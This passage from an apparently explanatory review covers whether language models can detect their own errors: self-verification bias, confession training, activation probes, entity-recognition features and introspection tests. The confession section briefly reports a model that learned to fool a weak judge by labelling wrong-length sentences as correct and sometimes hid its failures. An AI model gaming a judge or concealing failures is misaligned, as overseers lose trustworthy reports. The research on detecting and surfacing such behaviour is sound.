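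A likelier explanation for most of the problem is that whatever produced the error also makes it look right. The best evidence comes from models that answer questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six such models accepted 71% of wrong answers, close to Gemma's 68%. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had produced it, even though the prompt didn't identify its source. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases. These numbers might not carry over to factual questions, because errors of visual perception may differ from errors of memory.

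This bias may not be universal. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its own reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 checked the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the same family. Neither was consistently more lenient towards errors from its own family than towards errors from other families. The differences weren't statistically significant, and Fable 5 wasn't judging its own work, so this is weak evidence against the pattern in the medical models.

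### Rewarding a separate report

Even if a model detects a mistake, training may have taught it not to mention it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove the incentive to hide mistakes. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI asked it for a separate report, called a confession. The report covers what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

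The answer and the report are rewarded separately because a single reward would mix honesty with other goals, and admitting a fault might then lower the reward more than hiding it. With two rewards, the model keeps whatever its answer earned and gets more for an accurate report. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The reward for the answer favours the trick. In the report, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but a true admission is easy to back up with evidence. Honesty earns the higher reward in the report as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

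OpenAI tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. But its reports on its own answers became more accurate as training continued, and eventually it reported nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model failed to comply and then didn't admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The tests covered scheming, broken instructions and attempts to exploit the scoring as well as hallucination, so the average doesn't show how often the model admitted making up facts. The 4.4% is also a share of all cases, including those where the model complied. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it didn't admit more than a fifth of its failures.

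Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after a newer round of this training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to report that it had failed an objective, whereas the earlier version often reported being unsure. When the model had behaved well, its reports changed little. The training therefore seems to have made the reports more accurate rather than simply making the model report more failures.

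OpenAI found that when the model failed to admit a mistake, the cause was almost always ambiguous instructions or the model not realising it had made one. The second cause matters for hallucinations, because a model can count the words in a letter again, but if it has stored a false birthday, nothing in its answer will reveal the error. An honesty reward can't make it report a mistake it has no way to detect. The same limit applies to *self-report fine-tuning*, a related method described in *Split Personality Training* (2026) that trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions.

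### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the mistake a self-consistent error if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

In Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much less common as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are ones it would repeat.

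Self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in repeated samples, are also harder for it to recognise. Tan and colleagues had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judge their own answers using P(True). Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only between 0.53 and 0.75 when they were self-consistent. A measure of disagreement between samples did even worse on the self-consistent errors, at 0.36 to 0.54, which is nearly inevitable because the researchers had selected those errors for their lack of disagreement.

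Stated confidence may catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra samples, and the other repeated two of its eight. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.765 and 0.790, while the confidence stated with each answer reached 0.956 and 0.937. With so few errors, those figures could easily change in a larger test. Stated confidence was also somewhat unstable, crossing a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of answers when the researchers asked for it again in equivalent words.

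Another model can often detect an error that the first one can't. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore expose many of these errors, but it would rely on the second model's knowledge rather than the first model's self-knowledge.

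## Evidence from inside the network

A model's replies reveal only part of what it computes. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. Researchers with access to these numbers can look for signs of a coming error that don't appear in the replies.

Finding such a sign shows only that the information is present. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, for example from right and wrong answers. It might predict errors well even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Researchers test for use by altering the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. That evidence is stronger but not conclusive, since a large enough alteration can produce behaviour that the same activations would never cause in ordinary use.

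### Predicting errors from activations

Duan, Yang and Tam (*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, 2024) reported that the activations of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) then asked where in a reply the difference is clearest. They tested base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, excluding questions that a model refused to answer.

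Probing worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier work had usually probed the end of the sentence. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruct models. The first two rows use versions of each method that focus on the answer's tokens.

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Llama, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
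|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the least likely answer token | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On trivia, a probe that read the activations before the model wrote its answer did about as well as the token scores did afterwards. The probe may have been detecting how hard the question was for any model, a problem that affects every probe of this kind.

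The gap between the probes and the outputs also looks larger than it is, because the probes learned from graded answers to the same kind of question, while the token scores and P(True) had no training. After Fu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B similar training, its answerability judgements were about as good as the trivia probes' predictions.

The probes transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of truth, because the probes rarely did better than the token scores, which need no probe. The scoring was also generous, since it gave credit to probes that ranked the answers in reverse. The exceptions to the poor transfer were mostly between tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Similarly, the P(IK) predictor that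 Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia worked badly on story completion.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict, from the activations of a single answer, what pattern the 30 would follow. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The repeated mistakes that Tan and colleagues found hard to catch by questioning the model also seem hard to identify from its activations.

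In a final experiment, the probe chose among the 30 answers. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Part of that gain comes from selecting questions the model usually gets wrong, since its usual answer to those can't be right. But accuracy also rose somewhat overall, so the activations contained information about which answer was right that the model hadn't used when choosing.

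### A signal before the answer

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for a signal about a particular fact just before the model states it. They presented facts about football players, films, cities and songs as unfinished statements, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and applied a probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt.

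They labelled a fact "known" if more of the right answer's tokens were among the 500 most probable than in the least probable 30% of the vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. The results on new facts were:

| Model | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 82% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 83% | 56% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.551 | 82% | 82% |
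| Pythia 1.4B | 0.842 | 83% | 80% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.857 | 83% | 75% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.846 | 79% | 67% |

Tamoyan and colleagues measured the effect of size by how far the probe beat the baseline. In Pythia, this margin grew steadily from 0 to 12 points, mostly because the baseline fell. Larger models know more facts, which makes the two labels more evenly balanced. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that balance, was close to chance at 70 million parameters, then barely changed between 1.4 billion and 12 billion.

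The answerability judgements of the Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, improved over a much wider range of sizes. Small models may have the signal before they can report it, as Fu and colleagues' training results also suggest. However, the comparison with Qwen2.5 involves different model families and different tests.

In Gemma 2 2B, the probe's accuracy rose sharply over the first layers, levelled off around the fifth and dipped slightly in the last three. In Pythia 12B, it rose more slowly through the network. Tamoyan and colleagues also followed Pythia 1.4B through its pretraining, testing a saved copy every 5,000 steps. The probe found no signal in the untrained network. Accuracy on the facts used to train the probe rose quickly and then levelled off, while accuracy on new facts improved more gradually and was highest in the upper layers. But the finished 1.4B model beat the baseline by only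 3 points, so these trends describe a small effect.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. A director's name could be the 400th most probable continuation and still count as known, even though the model would give a different name. The study also dropped facts that fell between the two labels, which are probably the ones a model half remembers. Whatever the film, the right genre is much more likely than the right surname to be among the top 500 tokens, so the probe could have learned partly which kinds of fact are easy, even though Tamoyan and colleagues removed wordings that created false patterns.

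The probe's accuracy in Gemma 2 2B stayed near 80% when the name was in quotation marks or the prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about a cat. It fell to 76% when a question came before the statement, and to 65% when the prompt began with other facts about the same person, film, city or song. The drop to 65% suggests that the signal was not specific to one fact, unless the added facts also changed what the model could recall.

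### Directions for known and unknown names

To learn whether a model uses such a signal, researchers have to isolate something in the model that they can change. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of thousands. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and because few are active at once, many respond to something a person can name.

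"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The paper then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name.

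The team then steered the chat version of the model, which means adding a feature's direction to its activations as it processes a question. They used 100 questions about unknown names:

- Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every question. It could also make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player.
- Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model normally declined, but with this direction added it made up an answer.
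- Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined.

Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The sparse autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, on ordinary pretraining text, yet the directions changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Pretraining had evidently produced a way to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training seems to have connected it to declining. This fits Chen and colleagues' results for small base models, most of which had such a signal but didn't express it. A developer who trains a model to say "I don't know" may be teaching it to express a signal it already has.

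The directions also affected recall. When a model completes a fact, some of its later components attend to the name and copy information from it. The unknown-name direction made them attend less to the name, even if the model knew it, and the known-name direction made them attend more. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, steering shifted its answer as expected. But without steering, it tended to say "yes" even for unknown names, so its explicit answers reflected the signal poorly.

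### Strong steering and ordinary use

To get these effects, Ferrando and colleagues had added a direction about twice as large as the model's entire activation at that point. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the same features matter at the values they take on ordinary text. They paired questions about known and unknown names, copied the feature's value from the unknown name into the question about the known one, and measured how much of the usual difference in abstention this produced:

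$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{A_{\text{copied}} - A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}} - A_{\text{known}}}$$

Each *A* is an abstention rate. Suppose a model declines 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the rate for known names from 10% to 16%, the share is (16 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 0.1.

Che and Li first reproduced the strong steering effect in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. But copying either of the two published features at natural values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. Abstention increased only when they pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. The test can detect an effect, because it did so for a direction that controls refusals to follow instructions.

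They also tried a simpler direction, the average difference between a model's activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value from an unknown name had a strong effect, but replacing it with the value from a known name did little to stop the model from declining. In Gemma, copying had a weak effect and replacing had a stronger one. Llama may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes little, while Gemma may decline only when several signals are present together. If so, two model families can both distinguish known names from unknown ones but use that information differently when declining to answer.

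These results undercut the idea that the published feature works as a switch in ordinary use, but they don't show that name recognition has no effect on Gemma's answers. Ferrando and colleagues' removal experiment reduced abstention without adding an outsized value, although erasing a direction from the whole network can disturb other things.

### Declining by default

In a 2025 study in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers replaced parts of the model with more readable features and mapped how these features raised or lowered each other's activity on a single prompt.

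One prompt asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude hadn't learned about any athlete with that name, and it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Features for sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Surprisingly, much of that group's input came from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant. The model apparently declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default.

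When the question was about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to him activated the "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball".

Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. Strengthening the "known answer" features for Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But turning on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary values, the same weakness Che and Li found in the Gemma results. Anthropic's researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

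If the account is broadly right, caution and self-knowledge depend on different mechanisms in the network. Training could make the model more cautious by strengthening its default of declining to answer, so that it declines more questions of every kind. Or it could give the model better self-knowledge by improving the features that suppress this default, so that they respond only when the model has the answer.

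### Knowing a name without knowing the fact

The Claude circuit misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name any. For Karpathy, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and recognising the name had apparently been enough to turn off Claude's default of declining to answer. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined.

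This matches the HalluHard experiment, in which models declined questions about invented subjects more readily than questions about obscure real ones. It also limits what the known-name directions can explain. For 1,865 of the 3,669 names in Tamoyan and colleagues' data, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but failed on at least one other. Ferrando and colleagues deliberately excluded many such names. A signal attached to the name alone is the same for every question about it, so it can't show which facts the model will get wrong.

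They did find a feature in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, that came closer to this. They read it just before the model answered. On ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases such as "his condition was not disclosed". It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but well below that of the probes on answer tokens.

Recognition itself can also fail. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested it from the outside by asking recent models whether they knew various people, some of them invented. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to know 20% of the invented people, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know 5%. If recognition switches off a default refusal in these models, as it seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each false recognition is an opportunity to hallucinate. The two models could then hallucinate at different rates even if their default refusals were equally strong.

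### Where the yes-or-no judgement forms

Fu and colleagues tried to find which parts of the network determine whether a model says it can answer a question. They asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a factual question and scrambled the activations for the question's subject. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and recorded which restorations brought back the original "yes" or "no".

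The effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the 7-billion-parameter model, and the pattern was similar at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion. Earlier research on GPT models had located stored facts about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues conclude that the judgement is a separate step that follows recall.

Comparing layers across model families is risky, but there is also evidence from a single model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on facts mostly changed its early and middle layers, while training its judgement mostly changed the late ones. This could help explain why the judgement went out of date when the model learned new facts, since the late layers would still have been fitted to the signals the earlier layers produced before they changed.

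The late peak seems to show where a model settles on "yes" or "no", whether or not it has good grounds for the answer, so it is not a sign of good self-knowledge. It appeared in the two smallest models, whose judgements were barely better than chance. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Fu and colleagues found it both when the judgement was right and when it was wrong, although they looked at no more than three examples of each.

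The late peak does not conflict with the early signal in Gemma, because a probe finds the layers where information can be read, while tracing finds the layers where restoring it changes the reply. Fu and colleagues also caution that the peak's location depends on the prompt and on which tokens they alter.

This evidence comes from only a few model families. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only commercial model that researchers examined internally was Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a handful of prompts. None of the studies compared a model that often declines to answer with one of similar size that rarely does, so it is unclear whether such models differ in how well they recognise what they know or in how much recognition they need before they answer.

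## Whether the reports are about the model or about the question

A person who has never used a language model could guess, from the questions alone, that it will correctly name the capital of Norway but not the river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. A model might judge its own chances of answering correctly the same way, by how hard the question looks, and most tests would count this as self-knowledge.

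A judgement based on how hard a question looks is still useful, because hard-looking questions produce more errors. But it fails when a model lacks a fact that most models have, or has one that most lack. It also doesn't involve privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer couldn't get from the question alone.

### How far the question alone goes

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built an outside observer and measured how well it did:

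1. They asked LLaMA-3-8B factual questions and recorded which ones it got right.
2. They trained a probe to predict this from LLaMA's activations just before it answered.
3. They trained a second classifier to predict the same thing from the question alone. It received a numerical summary of the question from sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. An encoder that small can register a question's topic and form but can't store many facts.
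4. They subtracted the second AUROC from the first.

They call the second classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect, and treat the difference as the part due to self-awareness. The table gives results for four sets of questions. In the rows marked "new topics", the test questions covered subjects that the training questions didn't.

| Questions | Probe on LLaMA | Question only | Difference |
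|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, two-option questions removed, new topics | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, two-option questions removed | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the probe scored 0.888, while a classifier with no access to LLaMA scored 0.826. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the question alone accounts for 84% of the probe's apparent self-knowledge. The main reason is that LLaMA got most questions right in some of ParaRel's subjects and most wrong in others, so recognising the subject was nearly enough to predict whether an answer was right. Two-option questions provide another shortcut, because a guess is right half the time. Incomplete answer keys provide a third, because a classifier can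 learn which kinds of question have them. For example, if the key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors.

Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more information about the model once these shortcuts are gone, since the difference on ParaRel doubles with new topics. But the difference may have grown because the question-only classifier makes more mistakes on new topics, which leaves more to correct. Access to LLaMA's activations corrected 35% of the right-wrong pairs that this classifier had misordered on the original questions and 30% with new topics, so by this measure the model's contribution barely changed.

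The method can also err in either direction. The small encoder may miss cues that a larger model would catch, such as how obscure a name is, so some of the remaining difference could still come from the question. But the subtraction could remove a coarse kind of self-knowledge, such as any knowledge LLaMA has that it is weak on history, because the question-only classifier could learn the same pattern from LLaMA's right and wrong answers.

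A much simpler signal worked better than the probe on new topics. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and looked only at the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this signal had an AUROC of 0.692 on familiar topics and 0.731 on new ones, compared with the probe's 0.703 on new topics. These probabilities contain little information about a question's subject, so a classifier trained only on them has few shortcuts to learn.

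### One scale shared by many models

If each model's judgement of whether it could answer a question depended on its own memory, the judgements should differ where the models' memories differ. In *LLM Metacognition*, Moran, Whiting and Yao (2026) looked for such differences among 19 leading models. The study appeared on the website of the company Pareto AI and hasn't been peer reviewed. The researchers took questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, removed the passages, and asked each model whether it thought it could answer correctly. The model gave its reasoning and then replied "yes" or "no".

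Models that got more questions right were hardly more confident. For every 10 points of accuracy, average confidence rose by about 1 point (a slope of 0.097), and with 19 models this isn't distinguishable from no relationship (p = 0.5). This is a failure of calibration across models, but it is weak evidence about discrimination, because average confidence is the share of "yes" replies, which depends heavily on each model's threshold for saying yes.

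The better evidence is which questions drew a "yes". Suppose one model says "yes" to 80 of 100 questions and another says "yes" to 40, all of them among the 80. The models agree on only 60 questions, the most possible with those totals, but they may be ranking the questions identically and drawing the line in different places. Moran and colleagues therefore used tetrachoric correlation, a technique from psychological testing. It assumes that each "yes" or "no" reflects a hidden score above or below the model's threshold, and it estimates how closely two models' hidden scores agree. In this example, the estimate would be close to 1.

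They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that could produce all the correlations. A model's loading on a scale shows how closely its hidden scores follow that scale, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). One scale accounted for 55% of the variance, and Moran and colleagues interpret it as how difficult the question seems. On their account, all 19 models' answers depend on this same scale, and the models differ only in the point on it at which they stop answering "yes".

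A second scale accounted for another 30% of the variance. The researchers attribute it to models that say "yes" or "no" to almost everything, whose correlations are hard to estimate. They tested this by shuffling each model's replies among the questions, which destroys any real agreement but keeps the number of "yes" replies. The shuffled data still produced a similar scale, with about 25% of the variance. However, a figure caption in the same study gives about 2% for the largest factor in the shuffled data. If that figure is right, the second scale is much harder to dismiss as an artifact.

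Moran and colleagues conclude that the models aren't assessing their own abilities, but their factor analysis doesn't establish this because it finds what models have in common. Something that only one model can detect about itself would not form a common scale and would end up in the remainder with the noise. Models with a moderate share of "yes" replies had loadings above 0.9, so up to 19% (1 − 0.9²) of the variation in such a model's hidden scores is specific to that model. Among 19 models, each model's share would be about 1% of the total, which would look just like noise. Testing whether the remainder predicts the model's own errors would tell the two apart, but Moran and colleagues leave that question open.

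A shared scale would also appear if every model had excellent self-knowledge. Models learn from much the same text and know many of the same facts, so accurate reports of what they know would largely agree. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the models' judgements are more alike than their right and wrong answers are, but the study doesn't report how closely the answers correlated.

In a final experiment, the researchers tried to imitate all 19 models with Mistral-7B, a small open model outside the original set. They found the direction in its activations that separated "yes" from "no" and added it at different strengths. At the best strength for each target, Mistral matched about 80% of the target's replies. The best strengths also followed the targets' thresholds closely (R² = 0.78), but this relationship is nearly guaranteed, since a stronger push towards "yes" produces more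 "yes" replies. The 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that always said "yes" would do equally well on a target that says "yes" to 80% of questions.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete a task and then rate it in several ways from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. Rating effort is close to judging how hard the task was, so the success of effort ratings fits the view that such reports are largely about the task. On tasks that depended on recalling facts, though, ratings of ability and confidence were the better predictors. The researchers didn't test whether any of the ratings drew on privileged access.

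### Confidence that follows consistency

Training can greatly improve a model's predictions of its own accuracy, but the improvement doesn't show what the model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions covering science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option, which the researchers counted as its accuracy on that question. They tested the models on whole categories kept out of training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

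They compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

$$\text{output consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

*H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

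Before training, the confidence percentages that models stated had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, confidence measured by a probe on the activations had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the increase may come from this change in how the researchers measured confidence.

On the medical test questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high for many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, although the model's true accuracy was often lower. Most of the models showed the same pattern on science and medicine.

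Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training questions had included harder multiplications and single-digit additions, so little about the test was new. When models trained on arithmetic judged science and medicine questions, their confidence again followed consistency.

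Yax and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of self-assessment. On questions similar to those it was trained on, a model learns how well it does on particular kinds of problem. An outside observer could learn much the same from a record of the model's results, as Seo and colleagues' question-only classifier did. On unfamiliar topics, the model relies on how settled its answer is. This signal appeared earlier in training and carried over to new subjects, but it can't expose a mistake when the answer is settled. These are the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect by questioning a model about its answers.

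The confidence probe might have read consistency from the end of the network, where the model's answer probabilities are nearly complete. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the training with a probe halfway through. Confidence still followed consistency, but the close match with accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared. This supports a step in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration, that a model must estimate how its answers will be distributed before it gives one. The support is partial because these models had special training and could see the answer options.

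Yax and colleagues describe the consistency signal as "first-person", but their experiment doesn't show that it is private to the model. Some questions may get inconsistent answers from every model, and an observer might predict that from the wording. To show that the signal is private, they would have needed to find that a model predicts its own consistency better than it predicts another model's.

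### Letting a teammate answer

Asking a model whether it knows something may only produce a reply that seems plausible for that question. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by adapting experiments in which animals can opt out of a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, the prompt shows a model 50 earlier questions and whether an imaginary teammate got each one right. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. A model with self-knowledge should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

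Ackerman tested 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The questions were graduate-level science problems and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. A separate baseline test had shown which questions each model could answer.

The main measure was a partial correlation between the model's decision to answer and its correctness in the baseline test. This measures how closely the two go together after accounting for the question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and either the type of answer or a human difficulty rating. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

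Many models still showed a significant correlation, and newer models generally did better than older ones. But the highest correlation was 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation in decisions, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. The decisions followed the model's uncertainty more closely. On multiple-choice questions, their partial correlation with the entropy of the model's baseline probabilities reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. On unfamiliar topics, the confidence of Yax and colleagues' trained models also followed the spread of the answers more closely than whether the answers were correct.

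How a question looked often influenced whether a model passed on it at least as much as the model's uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted passing were misleading, because they were signs of questions the models were *better* at. For instance, several models tended to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those in the baseline test.

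An interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, compared the families using an earlier set of controls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek's chat model showed the ability on all four sets of questions. Claude models did better than their general ability would suggest, Gemini models did worse, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. Caution alone doesn't explain these differences, since Grok 3 passed on too many questions but chose them fairly well, while GPT-4.1 passed on too few and chose them poorly. Both the report and the later paper suggest post-training as a likely cause, because models of similar general ability differed.

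The later paper found that OpenAI's models almost always kept more questions than they should have. Claude Opus 4.1 also did poorly, despite being one of the strongest models. When the prompt let it explain its choices, it wrote in one reply that it had got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right and in another that it had got 32, though the prompt had never told it its score. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough for the team to beat its better member working alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on SimpleQA.

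Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Compared with decisions in the game, these ratings generally depended more on how hard the question looked and less on the model's own uncertainty. This may help explain why Moran and colleagues, who asked directly, found so much agreement among models.

The controls can only remove the cues that Ackerman included. They don't cover how often a name appears on the web, and the questions that college-educated people find hard aren't always the ones that language models find hard. Part of the remaining correlation could therefore reflect how hard the questions are for language models in general. Adding other models' errors on the same questions as a control would have tested this.

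A companion experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model knows what it would say. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can predict its own answer should avoid it. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers with how often they did so when told instead that the earlier answer had been lost. Even the best model made only about half of the extra changes that perfect self-prediction would produce. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an effect on both sets of questions that simpler strategies, such as choosing more randomly, couldn't explain. GPT-4.1 had been weak at deciding when to delegate, so a model can apparently have some idea of what it will say without judging well whether it will be right.

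### Predicting oneself better than others can

If the outside observer is another language model that can read the same question, researchers don't have to list every cue in the question. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection using this comparison. A model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data doesn't.

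Researchers trained models to answer hypothetical questions about their own behaviour. For example, a model asked which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji might reply "Togo". The hypothetical version asks for the second character of the model's response, so the right answer is "o". The researchers then trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new sets of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall.

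*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so it may predict itself better without any special access. The paper argues that a fair test has to compare the model with a very similar one.

The researchers did this with 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training them further. Some were near twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. In the grammar experiment, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They then asked the model in words which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable. If a model could introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match a twin's.

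A model's replies matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of its twins and other members of its family. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the questions. But their replies and probabilities often favoured different sentences, with only weak agreement beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 1 is complete agreement).

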